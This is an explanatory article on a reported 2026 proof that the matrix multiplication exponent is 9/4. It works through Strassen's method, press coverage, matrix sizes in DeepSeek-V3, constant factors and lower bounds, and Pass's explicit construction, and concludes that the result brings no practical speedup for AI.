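# Does the 9/4 matrix multiplication result make AI faster?

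## What was proved, and what the news said about AI

Matrix multiplication combines two rectangular tables of numbers (matrices) into a third. Computers do it constantly in graphics, scientific simulation and, above all, neural networks, the programs behind present AI systems. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a proof that establishes how fast the amount of arithmetic has to grow as the matrices get bigger. For two n-by-n matrices, it grows as n to the power 9/4, or n^2.25, while the method in school textbooks needs about n³. AI companies spend enormous sums on machines whose main job is to multiply matrices, so the gap between those two powers raises the question of whether AI can now run faster or cost less.

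### A small example, and a large one

Each entry in the product of two matrices comes from multiplying the numbers in a row of the first by those in a column of the second, in pairs, and adding the results. For example, suppose the first matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left entry of their product is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. The other three are 1×6 + 2×8 = 22, 3×5 + 4×7 = 43 and 3×6 + 4×8 = 50, so the product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

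That took eight multiplications and four additions. In general, the product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and each entry needs n multiplications. The total is n³ multiplications and almost as many additions. This row-times-column procedure is called the classical method.

A neural network consists of layers, and in a typical layer each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that are adjusted during training. The weights can be written as one matrix and the inputs as another, so computing the layer's outputs means multiplying two matrices. A language model, for instance, turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of several thousand numbers. If a prompt has 2,048 tokens and a layer turns each token's list of 4,096 numbers into a list of 16,384, the classical method takes 2,048 × 4,096 × 16,384 multiplications, or about 137 billion. A large model has dozens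 of such layers. Training adds roughly two more products of the same size per layer, because the program must also calculate how each weight and each input contributed to the error. The model's other operations involve much less arithmetic, though they don't always take much less time.

### What the exponent measures

The matrix multiplication exponent, written ω (omega), is the smallest power of n that describes how the amount of arithmetic needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows, up to arbitrarily small margins. Doubling n multiplies the work by eight if the exponent is 3, and by four if it is 2. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the product has n² entries and a computer has to produce every one of them. So ω lies between 2 and 3, but for over half a century nobody knew its exact value.

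An exponent leaves out the constant factor, the fixed multiplier in front of the power of n. An algorithm that takes 5n² steps and one that takes five million times n² steps both have exponent 2. Leaving out the constant is useful to theorists because the exponent then doesn't depend on the details of how steps are counted, but it is a serious omission for anyone multiplying particular matrices on a particular chip.

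### Strassen's seven products

In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed that ω is less than 3, which had been the natural guess. He found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Let the first matrix have the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second the rows (e, f) and (g, h). Strassen's method computes these products, shown with their values for the example above.

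| Product | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| m2 | (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| m3 | a(f − h) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| m4 | d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| m5 | (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| m6 | (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| m7 | (b − d)(g + h) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

Adding and subtracting these products gives the four entries of the answer. The top left entry is m1 + m4 − m5 + m7, which is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19. The top right is m3 + m5 = 22, the bottom left is m2 + m4 = 43, and the bottom right is m1 − m2 + m3 + m6 = 50. These are the same four numbers as before.

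The method isn't worthwhile for 2-by-2 matrices of numbers, because it saves one multiplication but raises the number of additions and subtractions from four to eighteen. It becomes useful because the letters a to h can also stand for whole matrices. The order of the factors matters when multiplying matrices, but the formulas stay correct because each of the seven products keeps the part from the first matrix on the left and the part from the second on the right. As Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) explains, one can therefore cut a big matrix into four blocks, treat them as the entries of a 2-by-2 matrix, and apply the method again inside each block product.

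Strassen's method multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices using seven block products of seven multiplications each, for a total of 49, while the classical method takes 64. For 8-by-8 matrices, the counts are 343 and 512. Each doubling of n multiplies Strassen's count by 7 and the classical count by 8. After k doublings, n is 2^k and Strassen's count is 7^k, which is about n^2.807 because 2^2.807 is about 7. At n = 1,024, after ten doublings, Strassen's method needs about 282 million multiplications and the classical method about 1.07 billion.

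The additions don't spoil the exponent, but they do eat up much of the gain. Adding two blocks takes one addition per entry, so each round of cutting costs 18 × (n/2)² additions and subtractions. Summed over all rounds, the whole bill comes to 7n^2.807 − 6n² operations, against 2n³ − n² for the classical method. The power is lower and the constant factor is higher, 7 where it had been 2. At n = 512 Strassen's method, with the cutting carried right down to single numbers, takes more operations in total than the classical one. At n = 1,024 it takes about 8% fewer, even though it has got rid of almost three quarters of the multiplications. (Stopping the cutting early, and finishing the small blocks classically, improves the total.)

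A block identity is a fixed recipe of this kind. It multiplies matrices cut into a v-by-v grid of blocks using fewer than v³ block products, and one can apply it again to compute each block product. A Strassen-type algorithm is one that repeats a small block identity, either Strassen's or a later one.

### From 2.81 to 9/4

After 1969 the known upper bound on ω kept falling, at first in large steps. According to Quanta Magazine, the next big improvement came in the late 1970s, when mathematicians took a fundamentally new approach and translated the problem into a question about tensors, which are three-dimensional tables of numbers. The table below lists milestones, with the factor by which the work grows when n doubles. The values from 1969 to August 2026 come from *OpenAI宣稱解開半世紀數學難題！矩陣乘法指數確定為2.25* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times (自由時報).

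| Date | Who | Upper bound on ω | Growth when n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 1969 | classical method | 3 | 8.00 |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | 7.00 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 5.74 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 | 5.19 |
| August 2026 | a team using AlphaEvolve, Google's AI tool for developing algorithms | 2.371177 | 5.17 |
| late September 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 | 4.78 |
| 2 October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 4.76 |

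Researchers lowered the exponent by less than 0.005 between 1990 and August 2026, and OpenAI's two results that autumn lowered it by another 0.12.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. OpenAI's proof of 2 October held for matrices of complex numbers. It derived the bound from how polynomial multiplication behaves in Strassen's theory of tensors. Outside OpenAI, Rafael Pass soon found an independent, constructive proof, and Houxi Lü extended the key step to number systems of every characteristic, including the finite ones that cryptographers use. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam then proved the bound over every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. On 27 October Shpilka (2026) set out the argument for other theorists in *Exposition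 of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

All of this concerned the upper bound. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam had also shown that OpenAI's style of argument could never get below 9/4, but a different style might have. Ruling that out requires a lower bound, which has to cover every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. Researchers had made almost no progress on lower bounds. Maier cites Markus Bläser's result that a computer needs about 2.5n² multiplications, which changes only the constant factor and leaves the exponent at 2. Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2.

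OpenAI's 111-page paper of 24 November proved them wrong. The proof is by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it to repeatedly compress a certain kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. A separate theorem, which OpenAI proved partly in companion papers, sets a minimum on the resources such networks need. Enough rounds of compression would bring a network below that minimum, so the algorithm cannot exist. The number 9/4 comes from geometry. OpenAI assigns each tensor a number that behaves like a distance. The three indices of a matrix product then form a triangle, and the critical case is a tripod with three equal arms, which yields the ratio 9/4.

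The paper also contains a lower bound for each particular n and results for rectangular matrices. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians read the published proof and noticed that its step about lists settles a question about Boolean circuits that had been open since the 1970s.

OpenAI supplied a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. According to Maier, the formal statement covers programs that may use constants, inputs, additions, subtractions and multiplications. Each operation counts as one unit, and every output must equal the matrix product exactly. The exponent for such programs is 9/4 over every field. The Lean version leaves out division, which the theorem in the paper allows. This hardly matters for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite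 fields, divisions can be removed from a program without changing the exponent.

The proof shows that ω is 9/4, so doubts about what this means for AI have to rest on other grounds, such as the terms of the formal statement. In that statement, every operation counts as one unit, no matter how long a chip takes to fetch the numbers from memory. The answer also has to be exact, whereas chips round their results.

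Only the October result could make a computer faster, because it is an upper bound, which rests on an algorithm. The November theorem limits what anyone can find in future, so it doesn't speed up any program.

### The coverage of November 2026

Seven news reports from the week after the release, in English, Russian, Chinese and Swedish, contain no promise of faster or cheaper AI. Five of them explicitly say the result brings no direct gain.

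Two of the seven gave readers a reason to think a smaller exponent means faster AI, but neither drew that conclusion. Antipov (2026), in *Быстрее уже невозможно*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, wrote that the result is especially interesting for the AI industry because large neural networks constantly multiply huge arrays of numbers, which takes a great deal of computing. Antipov added that the proof by itself will not speed up existing processors or cut the cost of training, since real performance depends on chip design, memory access speed and how programmers implement the algorithm. DoNews' *OpenAI宣布证明矩阵乘法指数ω精确等于9/4* (2026), a machine-written brief on a Chinese technology site, called the exponent crucial for machine learning and image processing, but added that constant factors and hardware limit what the result means in practice.

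The other sources that denied a speedup gave similar reasons. 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, pointed out that OpenAI's count of operations belongs to a theoretical model of computing. The count is not the running time of a real chip, and it will not directly make existing GPUs (the processors on which most AI runs) faster. Maier also concluded that it "would not change practical computing." Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* on the small Pakistani site Paktechstan, wrote that "nothing gets faster tomorrow". Besides the idealised model, Faisal gave the reason that methods with exponents well below 3 have such large overheads that chips rarely use them.

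自由時報 was a little more careful. It reported that the result does not mean AI model training or GPU performance can immediately improve by the same proportion, wording that still allows for a smaller or later improvement. It added that the benefit to users still depends on the size of the matrices, the implementation and the hardware.

On social media, the excitement was about mathematics rather than the speed of AI. Techkoll's *OpenAI hävdar i ny preprint att matrismultiplikationens exponent är exakt 9/4* (2026), an AI-written brief on a Swedish news site, relayed a post on X by a user named Deedy. Deedy suggested that in research on algorithms, the problem may be second in importance only to P versus NP, the question whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Deedy also noted that the exponent was 31st on a list of the 500 leading unsolved problems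 in mathematics. Techkoll also pointed to a thread on the discussion site Hacker News, with 77 comments at the time, titled "Matrix Multiplication is Θ(n^2.25)". That title is a slightly stronger claim than ω = 9/4. The symbol Θ means that the number of operations stays within a constant factor of n^2.25, while an exponent of 9/4 allows extra factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. DoNews correctly reported that there is an algorithm for every exponent above 9/4 and none for any exponent below it.

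If people promised faster AI that week, they probably did so in scattered posts and comments, and established outlets did not repeat the claim. That doesn't settle whether the result makes AI faster, because the denials are only a sentence or two long and include no measurement or worked example. Reporters are right that hardware matters, but it could reduce a tenfold saving on paper to a twofold saving on the chip, which AI companies would still welcome.

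The theorem also doesn't mean that computers can't multiply matrices faster. The headline of Antipov's article means "Faster is no longer possible", which is correct only about ω. Present AI systems use the classical method, whose number of operations grows as n³, far faster than the theorem's lower limit. Engineers can also make a chip do the same arithmetic in less time, and theorems about operation counts have no bearing on that.

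### The precedent of 2024

The promise that is hard to find in November 2026 appeared two and a half years earlier, in coverage of a far smaller result. Theorists had lowered the upper bound on ω from about 2.3729 to about 2.3716. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) quoted William Kuszmaul, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard University, who called it the biggest improvement in more than a decade. The article said that even slight improvements could eventually save significant time, computing power and money, but that for now theorists' interest was mainly theoretical.

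Other sites made stronger claims. Lifeboat Foundation's *At the heart of AI, matrix math has just seen its biggest* (2024) shared an article with the line "Matrix multiplication breakthrough could lead to faster, more efficient AI models". Kowatek used the same line as the title of a blog post, which explains that matrix products make up much of the work of an AI model, so computing them in fewer steps could speed up training, make execution more efficient, and let developers train more complex models in less time.

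The phrase "fewer steps" is misleading because the comparison is with the previous record algorithm, which no AI system was running. Chips used the classical method before the result and kept using it afterwards, so the improvement removed no step from any training run. Even compared with the previous record algorithm, cutting the exponent by 0.0013 saves only about 1.2% of the operations for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, on the most generous assumption that both algorithms have the same constant factor.

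The 2026 drop is about ninety times as large as the 2024 one, so its size is no longer a good reason to dismiss it. The second objection still holds, because 9/4 replaces a record that AI systems never used. The comparison that matters for AI is between a 9/4 algorithm, or any other fast algorithm, and the classical method on the chips that companies own.

### What a claim of faster AI has to show

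A lower exponent makes AI faster only if four conditions all hold.

1. The algorithm must need fewer operations at the sizes in use. The matrices in AI models have thousands or tens of thousands of rows and columns, and an exponent describes what happens as n grows without end. At a fixed n the constant factor counts as well, as it already does for Strassen's method at n = 512.

2. It must run faster on real chips. A computer also has to carry out the extra additions, store the intermediate results and move all of it to and from memory. The comparison is with programs for the classical method that engineers have tuned for years, on chips with circuits built for that method.

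3. The answers must stay accurate enough. In exact arithmetic Strassen's method gives the same result as the classical one, but AI chips round heavily, often to 16 bits or fewer per number. In the small example above, the entry 19 came out of 65 + 8 − 24 − 30. When large numbers nearly cancel, the rounding errors in them stay behind in a small answer.

4. The products that get faster must take up a large enough share of the whole job. If they account for half of the running time, then even an algorithm that did them in no time at all would make the job only twice as fast.

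## What the exponent says at the matrix sizes AI uses

The first of those conditions depends on the sizes in use, which developers of open-weight models publish along with the weights. According to its 2024 technical report, DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, a length known as the hidden size. The first three of its 61 layers each contain an ordinary feed-forward block, which expands each list to 18,432 numbers and then shrinks it back to 7,168. Each of the other 58 layers has 256 narrower blocks, called experts, which are only 2,048 numbers wide. The model picks eight of them for each token, and one further expert handles every token. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, kept the same hidden size and expert width in its Kimi K2 of July 2025 but raised the number of experts to 384.

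A matrix product has three dimensions: the number of rows in the first matrix, the length it shares with the second, and the number of columns in the second. In a feed-forward block, the model's design fixes the last two, and the first is the number of tokens processed together. If DeepSeek-V3 processes a document of 8,192 tokens all at once, the product in the first three layers is 8,192 × 7,168 × 18,432, which isn't far from square. In the later layers, each token goes to eight of 256 experts, so an expert receives 256 tokens on average, and its product is 256 × 7,168 × 2,048.

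If the model is writing answers for 128 users at once, one token at a time for each, an expert receives four tokens on average, and the product shrinks to 4 × 7,168 × 2,048. Serving more users together gives each expert more tokens, but it takes thousands of users to make the product anywhere near square.

The matrices in attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another, have a different short side. Each of DeepSeek-V3's 128 attention heads represents each token with 192 numbers for this comparison, so comparing 8,192 tokens means multiplying an 8,192 × 192 matrix by a 192 × 8,192 matrix in every head.

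### Why the saving isn't 861-fold

Multiplying two square matrices with n = 8,192, about the size of the largest products in AI, takes 8,192³, or 5.5×10^11, multiplications by the classical method. The exponent 9/4 alone doesn't give the saving at this size, because it leaves out constant factors. If they are ignored, the count falls from n³ to n^2.25, a reduction by a factor of n^0.75, or 861. A saving that large on the main operation of AI would be worth a great deal of money.

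The division is invalid because n^2.25 omits a constant factor, C. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) defines the exponent in the usual way, which sets no limit on C and lets it grow as the power approaches 9/4. The saving at n = 8,192 is therefore at best 861/C.

The next table assumes an algorithm that takes exactly C × n^2.25 multiplications and shows how its crossover size depends on C. Above that size, which is C^(4/3), the algorithm needs fewer multiplications than the classical method.

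| Constant factor C | Saving at n = 8,192 | Crossover size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 861-fold | 1 |
| 10 | 86-fold | 22 |
| 100 | 8.6-fold | 464 |
| 1,000 | none | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | none | 100,000,000 |

All five algorithms have the exponent 9/4. The last one would become worth using for matrices with 10^16 entries, which take up 20 petabytes each at two bytes per entry.

The constant disappears when theorists compute ω. Doğan and colleagues take the smallest number of products needed to multiply matrices with 2^N rows and columns, take its base-2 logarithm, divide by N, and let N go to infinity. An extra factor of a million in the number of products adds about 20 to the logarithm, and so about 20/N to the estimated exponent. That is 0.02 at N = 1,000, and it approaches zero as N grows. But for matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, N is only 13, so the same factor adds about 1.5 and makes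 the method far worse than the classical one.

The proof of the upper bound ends with a similar limit. It compares two estimates for multiplying polynomials with *a* coefficients each, a^(4/3) and (2a − 1)^(3/ω), and gives 9/4 only as *a* goes to infinity, where the factor of 2 stops mattering. At a = 1,000, this comparison alone gives only ω ≤ 2.48.

None of this shows that the constant is large. Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) explicitly constructs a block identity whose exponent is arbitrarily close to 9/4, so one can calculate the resulting algorithm's constant.

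Another theoretical result from the same autumn shows how large a crossover size can be. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of setting yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of three-variable conditions, called clauses. Both algorithms beat exponential time in the limit, which many theorists had thought impossible. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the size at which Anthropic's proved bound for counting solutions starts to beat the best older algorithms. With as many clauses as variables, that size was about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lowered it to about 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

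The 3-SAT numbers don't carry over to matrices, and the comparison is a bit unfair to the 9/4 result. According to Majdoddin, the gap in 3-SAT comes from the algorithm's structure. Its advantage grows extremely slowly with problem size, and better constants can't close the gap. The 9/4 result's advantage, n^0.75, grows fast, so a moderate constant would matter little.

### A minimum that holds at every size

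OpenAI's November paper gives a lower bound that applies at n = 8,192. Maier reports that an arithmetic circuit (a fixed list of arithmetic steps) for multiplying n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions. The bound holds for every n from 2 upwards and doesn't count additions. At n = 8,192 the minimum is 3.2×10^8, about 1/1,700 of the classical count.

Faisal also gives a higher minimum for bilinear algorithms, which need at least n^(9/4) products. Each product in a bilinear algorithm multiplies a combination of entries from the first matrix by a combination of entries from the second, as all seven of Strassen's products do. A general circuit may also mix entries from both matrices within one factor. Rewriting it in bilinear form at most doubles the number of products, so the minimum for general circuits is half as high.

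The theorem is about infinitely large matrices, but it has consequences at particular sizes because of an old rule of Strassen's, which Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) use throughout *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*. If r bilinear products are enough to multiply n-by-n matrices, repeating the recipe on blocks within blocks shows that ω is at most log r / log n. With n = 2 and r = 7, this gives Strassen's 2.807. Now that ω is known to be 9/4, the rule also gives a minimum number of products for each size. For n = 8,192, any recipe needs at least 638 million. A recipe with 600 million would give an exponent of 2.243, which is impossible because it is below 9/4.

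| At n = 8,192 | Multiplications | Classical count divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 5.5×10^11 | 1 |
| Strassen's method, repeated down to single numbers | 9.7×10^10 | 5.7 |
| Minimum for bilinear algorithms | 6.4×10^8 | 861 |
| Minimum for any arithmetic circuit | 3.2×10^8 | 1,722 |
| Bläser's older minimum, 2.5n² | 1.7×10^8 | 3,277 |

At n = 8,192, no bilinear algorithm can reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of 861, to about 638 million. For 2-by-2 matrices, the same bound is 4.76, which means at least five multiplications, but Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that seven are necessary. The true minimum at n = 8,192 may likewise be well above 638 million, and the theorem doesn't supply an algorithm that reaches it.

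The last two rows of the table show why engineers working on AI learn little from the November result about how much room there is for improvement. Going from 2.5n² to n^2.25 is an enormous step in theory because it raises the exponent. At n = 8,192, though, it not quite doubles the number of multiplications known to be unavoidable, and below about n = 600 Bläser's bound is still higher. At n = 8,192, the known bounds left room for up to a 3,277-fold reduction in multiplications before the result and leave room for up to a 1,722-fold reduction now. Strassen's method, the most widely known fast algorithm, achieves a 5.7-fold reduction.

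### What the minimum doesn't cover

The minimum applies to programs that compute the exact product for every pair of matrices by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. AI developers don't have to meet any of these conditions.

The most obvious requirement to drop is exactness. The product of two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices is a sum of 8,192 simpler matrices, each made from one column of the first and one row of the second. A program can estimate the product by adding a random sample of these matrices and scaling up the sum. Each takes n² multiplications, so a sample of four takes 2.7×10^8, which is below the minimum. That estimate would be very inaccurate, and useful versions need many more samples, but the theorem doesn't limit a program that may make errors of a fixed size.

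The theorem does cover one kind of approximate recipe, in which the error can be made as small as desired by choosing a parameter close enough to zero. Amanov and colleagues note that allowing such recipes leaves ω unchanged and that Strassen's rule still holds for them, so these recipes also need at least n^(9/4) products.

The minimum also depends on the requirement that a method work for "every possible pair" of matrices. If one matrix has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, the product takes n² multiplications, or 6.7×10^7. Sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero, also need fewer multiplications if the program knows where the zeros are. Once a model has finished training, its weights no longer change, so a program can be written for one particular weight matrix and multiply by fixed numbers. The theorem treats both matrices as unknown inputs, and 凤凰网 specifies that the minimum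 counts only "non-scalar" multiplications, which excludes multiplication by a fixed number. The minimum, as OpenAI stated it, therefore doesn't apply to such a program. Knowing the weights in advance may not help much, but this theorem can't rule it out.

An arithmetic circuit can't compare two numbers, look up a result in a table or manipulate single bits, all of which real processors do. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers also counts the same as multiplying two 64-bit numbers, so the count doesn't reflect that low-precision arithmetic takes less work.

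Finally, a developer can avoid computing some matrix products. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, which avoids about 97% of the multiplications needed to run all 256. A developer can also replace a matrix product with another operation, as long as the model still works, and bounds on matrix multiplication don't apply to that operation.

### Thin products

Most of the products in DeepSeek-V3 aren't square, so the exponent 9/4 doesn't describe them. As Uznański's *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products* (2026) points out, an improvement for square matrices need not bring a comparable one for every rectangular shape. Uznański extended OpenAI's October method to rectangles, and Amanov and colleagues then proved the bounds over every field. Write the three sides as n^a, n^b and n^c, with a the largest and c the smallest. The exponent is a + b if c(a + b)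 ≤ ab, and otherwise it is at most

(ab + bc + ca)² / (4abc).

With a = b = c = 1, the formula gives 9/4. The first case covers very thin products. In that case, a + b is the exponent for the number of entries in the largest of the three matrices. No method can achieve a lower exponent, because it has to read or write all of those entries.

Multiplying an n-by-n weight matrix by a batch of n^k tokens has exponent 2 for every k up to 1/2, so the work grows no faster than the size of the weight matrix, up to an arbitrarily small margin in the exponent. For n = 8,192, k = 1/2 gives a batch of about 90 tokens. Before OpenAI's results, the proven limit was k = 0.321, or 18 tokens. Faisal reports that OpenAI's November paper places the true limit between 1/2 and 2/3. Zhou (2026) writes in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* that the rectangular exponents are now known exactly.

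The exponent again leaves out the constant factor, so this does not mean that a model can process 90 tokens with the work of one. The classical method does 90 times the work of a single token, so a constant factor of 90 is enough to cancel the gain, compared with 861 in the square case.

The third column below shows the saving an algorithm would bring for the matrix shapes in DeepSeek-V3 if its constant were 1. It is the classical count divided by the result of Amanov and colleagues' formula for each shape. If the constant were as large as this ratio, the saving would disappear. The last column is a strict limit on the saving. Doğan and colleagues prove that a bilinear algorithm needs at least as many products as the largest of the three matrices has entries. The classical count is that number of entries times the shortest side, so the saving can't exceed the shortest side.

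| Product | Classical multiplications | Saving if the constant were 1 | Strict limit on the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, 8,192 tokens (8,192 × 7,168 × 18,432) | 1.1×10^12 | 1,000 | 7,168 |
| Attention scores, one head (8,192 × 192 × 8,192) | 1.3×10^10 | 172 | 192 |
| One expert, 256 tokens (256 × 7,168 × 2,048) | 3.8×10^9 | 175 | 256 |
| One expert, 4 tokens (4 × 7,168 × 2,048) | 5.9×10^7 | 4 | 4 |

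The first row describes only three of the model's 61 layers. In the other rows, the largest constant factor a faster algorithm could have and still beat the classical method is several times smaller. It is especially small when the model writes its answers, and in the last row an algorithm with a constant of 5 would already lose. Larger batches raise this limit for the experts, where the number of tokens is the shortest dimension, but not for attention, where the shortest dimension is fixed at 192. With a single token, the product is a matrix times a vector, and the classical method uses each weight exactly once, so a faster algorithm can't save any work.

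## How large the constants of the 9/4 algorithms are

For the largest products in DeepSeek-V3, an algorithm with exponent 9/4 would save multiplications only if its constant factor were below about 1,000. OpenAI's proof of October 2026 doesn't give the constant because it doesn't construct an algorithm. Amir Shpilka and Rafael Pass have since constructed explicit algorithms, and Pass's formulas are detailed enough to calculate how large the matrices would have to be to save multiplications.

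### A proof without an algorithm

The most direct way to bound ω from above is to write down an algorithm, count its multiplications and take a logarithm, as with Strassen's seven multiplications. OpenAI instead used Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum, from the 1980s. In this theory, every computing problem of the right kind, such as multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices, is a tensor. A spectral point is a rule that assigns a number to every tensor. The number for two problems done side by side must be the sum of their numbers, and the number for one problem nested inside the other must be the product. If problem A can be solved by means of problem B, A's number must not be larger than B's.

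Amanov and colleagues state the theorem that makes these rules useful. If every spectral point assigns problem S a number no larger than the one it assigns problem T, then one can use T to solve S, at least when both are nested inside themselves a great many times. So OpenAI only had to show that no spectral point assigns 2-by-2 matrix multiplication a number above 2^(9/4), or about 4.76. It did this by comparing matrix products with products of polynomials, whose computational complexity is known.

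So recipes exist with exponents as close to 9/4 as anyone likes, but the proof doesn't give one explicitly. Pass remarks that OpenAI got its bound "without explicitly constructing the corresponding algorithms". Xie (2026) describes the proof the same way in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of the mathematics OpenAI released that month.

The theorem about spectral points also doesn't give the size of the constants. When N copies of a problem are nested, the theorem allows the amount of computation to include an extra factor that grows with N, as long as it grows more slowly than any exponential. For matrices with 8,192 rows, N is only 13, and the proof puts no limit on the factor at that size.

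### Packing polynomial products

Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* reaches the same exponent through a construction. It relies on a way to multiply polynomials using few multiplications. If one polynomial has *a* coefficients and another has *b*, the obvious method takes *a* × *b* multiplications. Evaluating both at *a* + *b* − 1 points, multiplying the values at each point, and reconstructing the product from the results takes only *a* + *b* − 1, not counting multiplications by fixed numbers. Pass uses this by turning one large matrix product into products of smaller matrices whose entries are polynomials.

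The basic step gets c + 2 polynomial products out of c. A small case with c = 5 shows how. Let A be a polynomial in z with two coefficients, and suppose one wants its products with six others of the same length, P₁ to P₆. Each takes three multiplications, so the six take 18. Pass instead forms five combinations,

E_j = P_j − z·P_(j+1), for j = 1 to 5,

and multiplies each of them by A. When the results are shifted and added, everything in the middle cancels:

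A·E₁ + z·A·E₂ + z²·A·E₃ + z³·A·E₄ + z⁴·A·E₅ = A·P₁ − z⁵·A·P₆.

This is a telescoping sum. The first term on the right contains the powers z⁰ to z², and the second contains z⁵ to z⁷, so A·P₁ can be read off. Subtracting A·E₁ from A·P₁ leaves z·A·P₂, subtracting A·E₂ from A·P₂ leaves z·A·P₃, and so on to P₆.

So far this takes 20 multiplications, compared with 18 the direct way, because each of the five combinations has three coefficients and takes four multiplications to multiply by A. But the sum has no z³ or z⁴ terms, and Pass uses those two powers to compute part of another product. Let Q be a polynomial with three coefficients. Pass multiplies these coefficients by a small parameter ε and adds one to the existing z² coefficient of each of the first three combinations. The telescoping sum then contains the extra term ε·z²·A·Q. The two middle coefficients of A·Q appear at z³ and z⁴, and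 dividing by ε recovers them. The rest of the term leaves an error proportional to ε in the other results, which a later step removes.

Computing those two middle coefficients separately would take three multiplications. The five products therefore use 20 multiplications to do work that would otherwise take 21.

### From packings to a block identity

A saving of one in 21 has to be repeated many times before it amounts to much. Pass does this with polynomials in several variables, packing once in each variable. With two variables c² products replace (c + 2)², and with 2d variables c^(2d) products replace (c + 2)^(2d). Not all of the results are usable, because the next step needs them in the same form as the products that went in. For c = 4 and two variables, 16 products give 36 results, of which 26 have the right form. For 2d variables, Pass proves that the number of usable results is at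 least

w = (c + 2)^(2d) / (d + 1).

All these products still share the factor A. Pass removes that restriction by encoding many different first factors in one polynomial and running the packing at 2w − 1 points, which increases the work by less than a factor of two.

When the coefficients are matrices, the packing turns w products of matrices with w columns into fewer than 2w products of matrices with only c^(2d) columns, but it makes the polynomials longer. The same method shrinks the number of rows and the shared dimension when the two factors and their product exchange roles. Two such steps lengthen both polynomials equally, and Pass calls them a round.

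The construction starts with an ordinary v-by-v matrix product and polynomials of a single coefficient. After k rounds, the matrices have only w² rows and columns, and the polynomials are long. Pass multiplies these matrices classically and multiplies the polynomials by evaluating them at points. A final interpolation removes ε, which makes the recipe exact but even larger. The result is a block identity, which Pass applies recursively to each block product, as Strassen did.

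All the coefficients are rational, so in principle someone could write a program for the algorithm. Aristotle, an AI system for formal proofs, produced a Lean version of about 3,600 lines that counts additions as well as multiplications. But the algorithm is impractical to run. Pass calls it "galactic", a term theorists use for an algorithm that is faster only at sizes too large ever to occur, and explains that "the constants hidden in the O(·) notation are enormous."

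The lowest exponent depends on c. With enough variables and rounds, Pass can reach every exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

The upper logarithm measures how fast the polynomials lengthen, and the lower one measures how much each packing gains. At c = 2 the formula gives an exponent of 3, the same as the classical method. The exponent falls to 2.56 at c = 4, 2.37 at c = 10 and 2.26 at c = 100, and approaches 9/4 as c grows.

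### How large the blocks have to be

Pass doesn't give a numerical value for v, but one can calculate how large it must be from the conditions in the proof. Each round multiplies the number of products by 64 and lengthens the polynomials by a factor of about ρ = 1 + 3/(c − 1) in each of 6d variables. In return it shrinks the side of the matrices by a factor Λ, which is the square of w/c^(2d), rounded down before squaring. To get an exponent below a target τ, the proof requires

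64 · ρ^(6d) < Λ^τ.

If c = 4 and the target is Strassen's exponent, 2.807, then ρ is 2 and w/c^(2d) is 2.25^d/(d + 1). The condition narrowly fails at d = 71, where its left side is 2^432 and its right side is about 2^431.7. It first holds at d = 72, where the two sides are 2^438 and about 2^438.2. The value of w is then 36^72/73, or about 10^110. After k rounds, the side of the block identity is w² · Λ^k, which is more than w², or about 10^220.

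The table repeats the calculation for two other targets. Each d is the smallest value that satisfies the condition for the c in its row.

| Exponent to beat | c | d | w | The block side exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (classical method) | 4 | 37 | 10^56 | 10^112 |
| 2.807 (Strassen) | 4 | 72 | 10^110 | 10^220 |
| 2.371177 (record of August 2026) | 20 | 1,608 | 10^4,314 | 10^8,628 |

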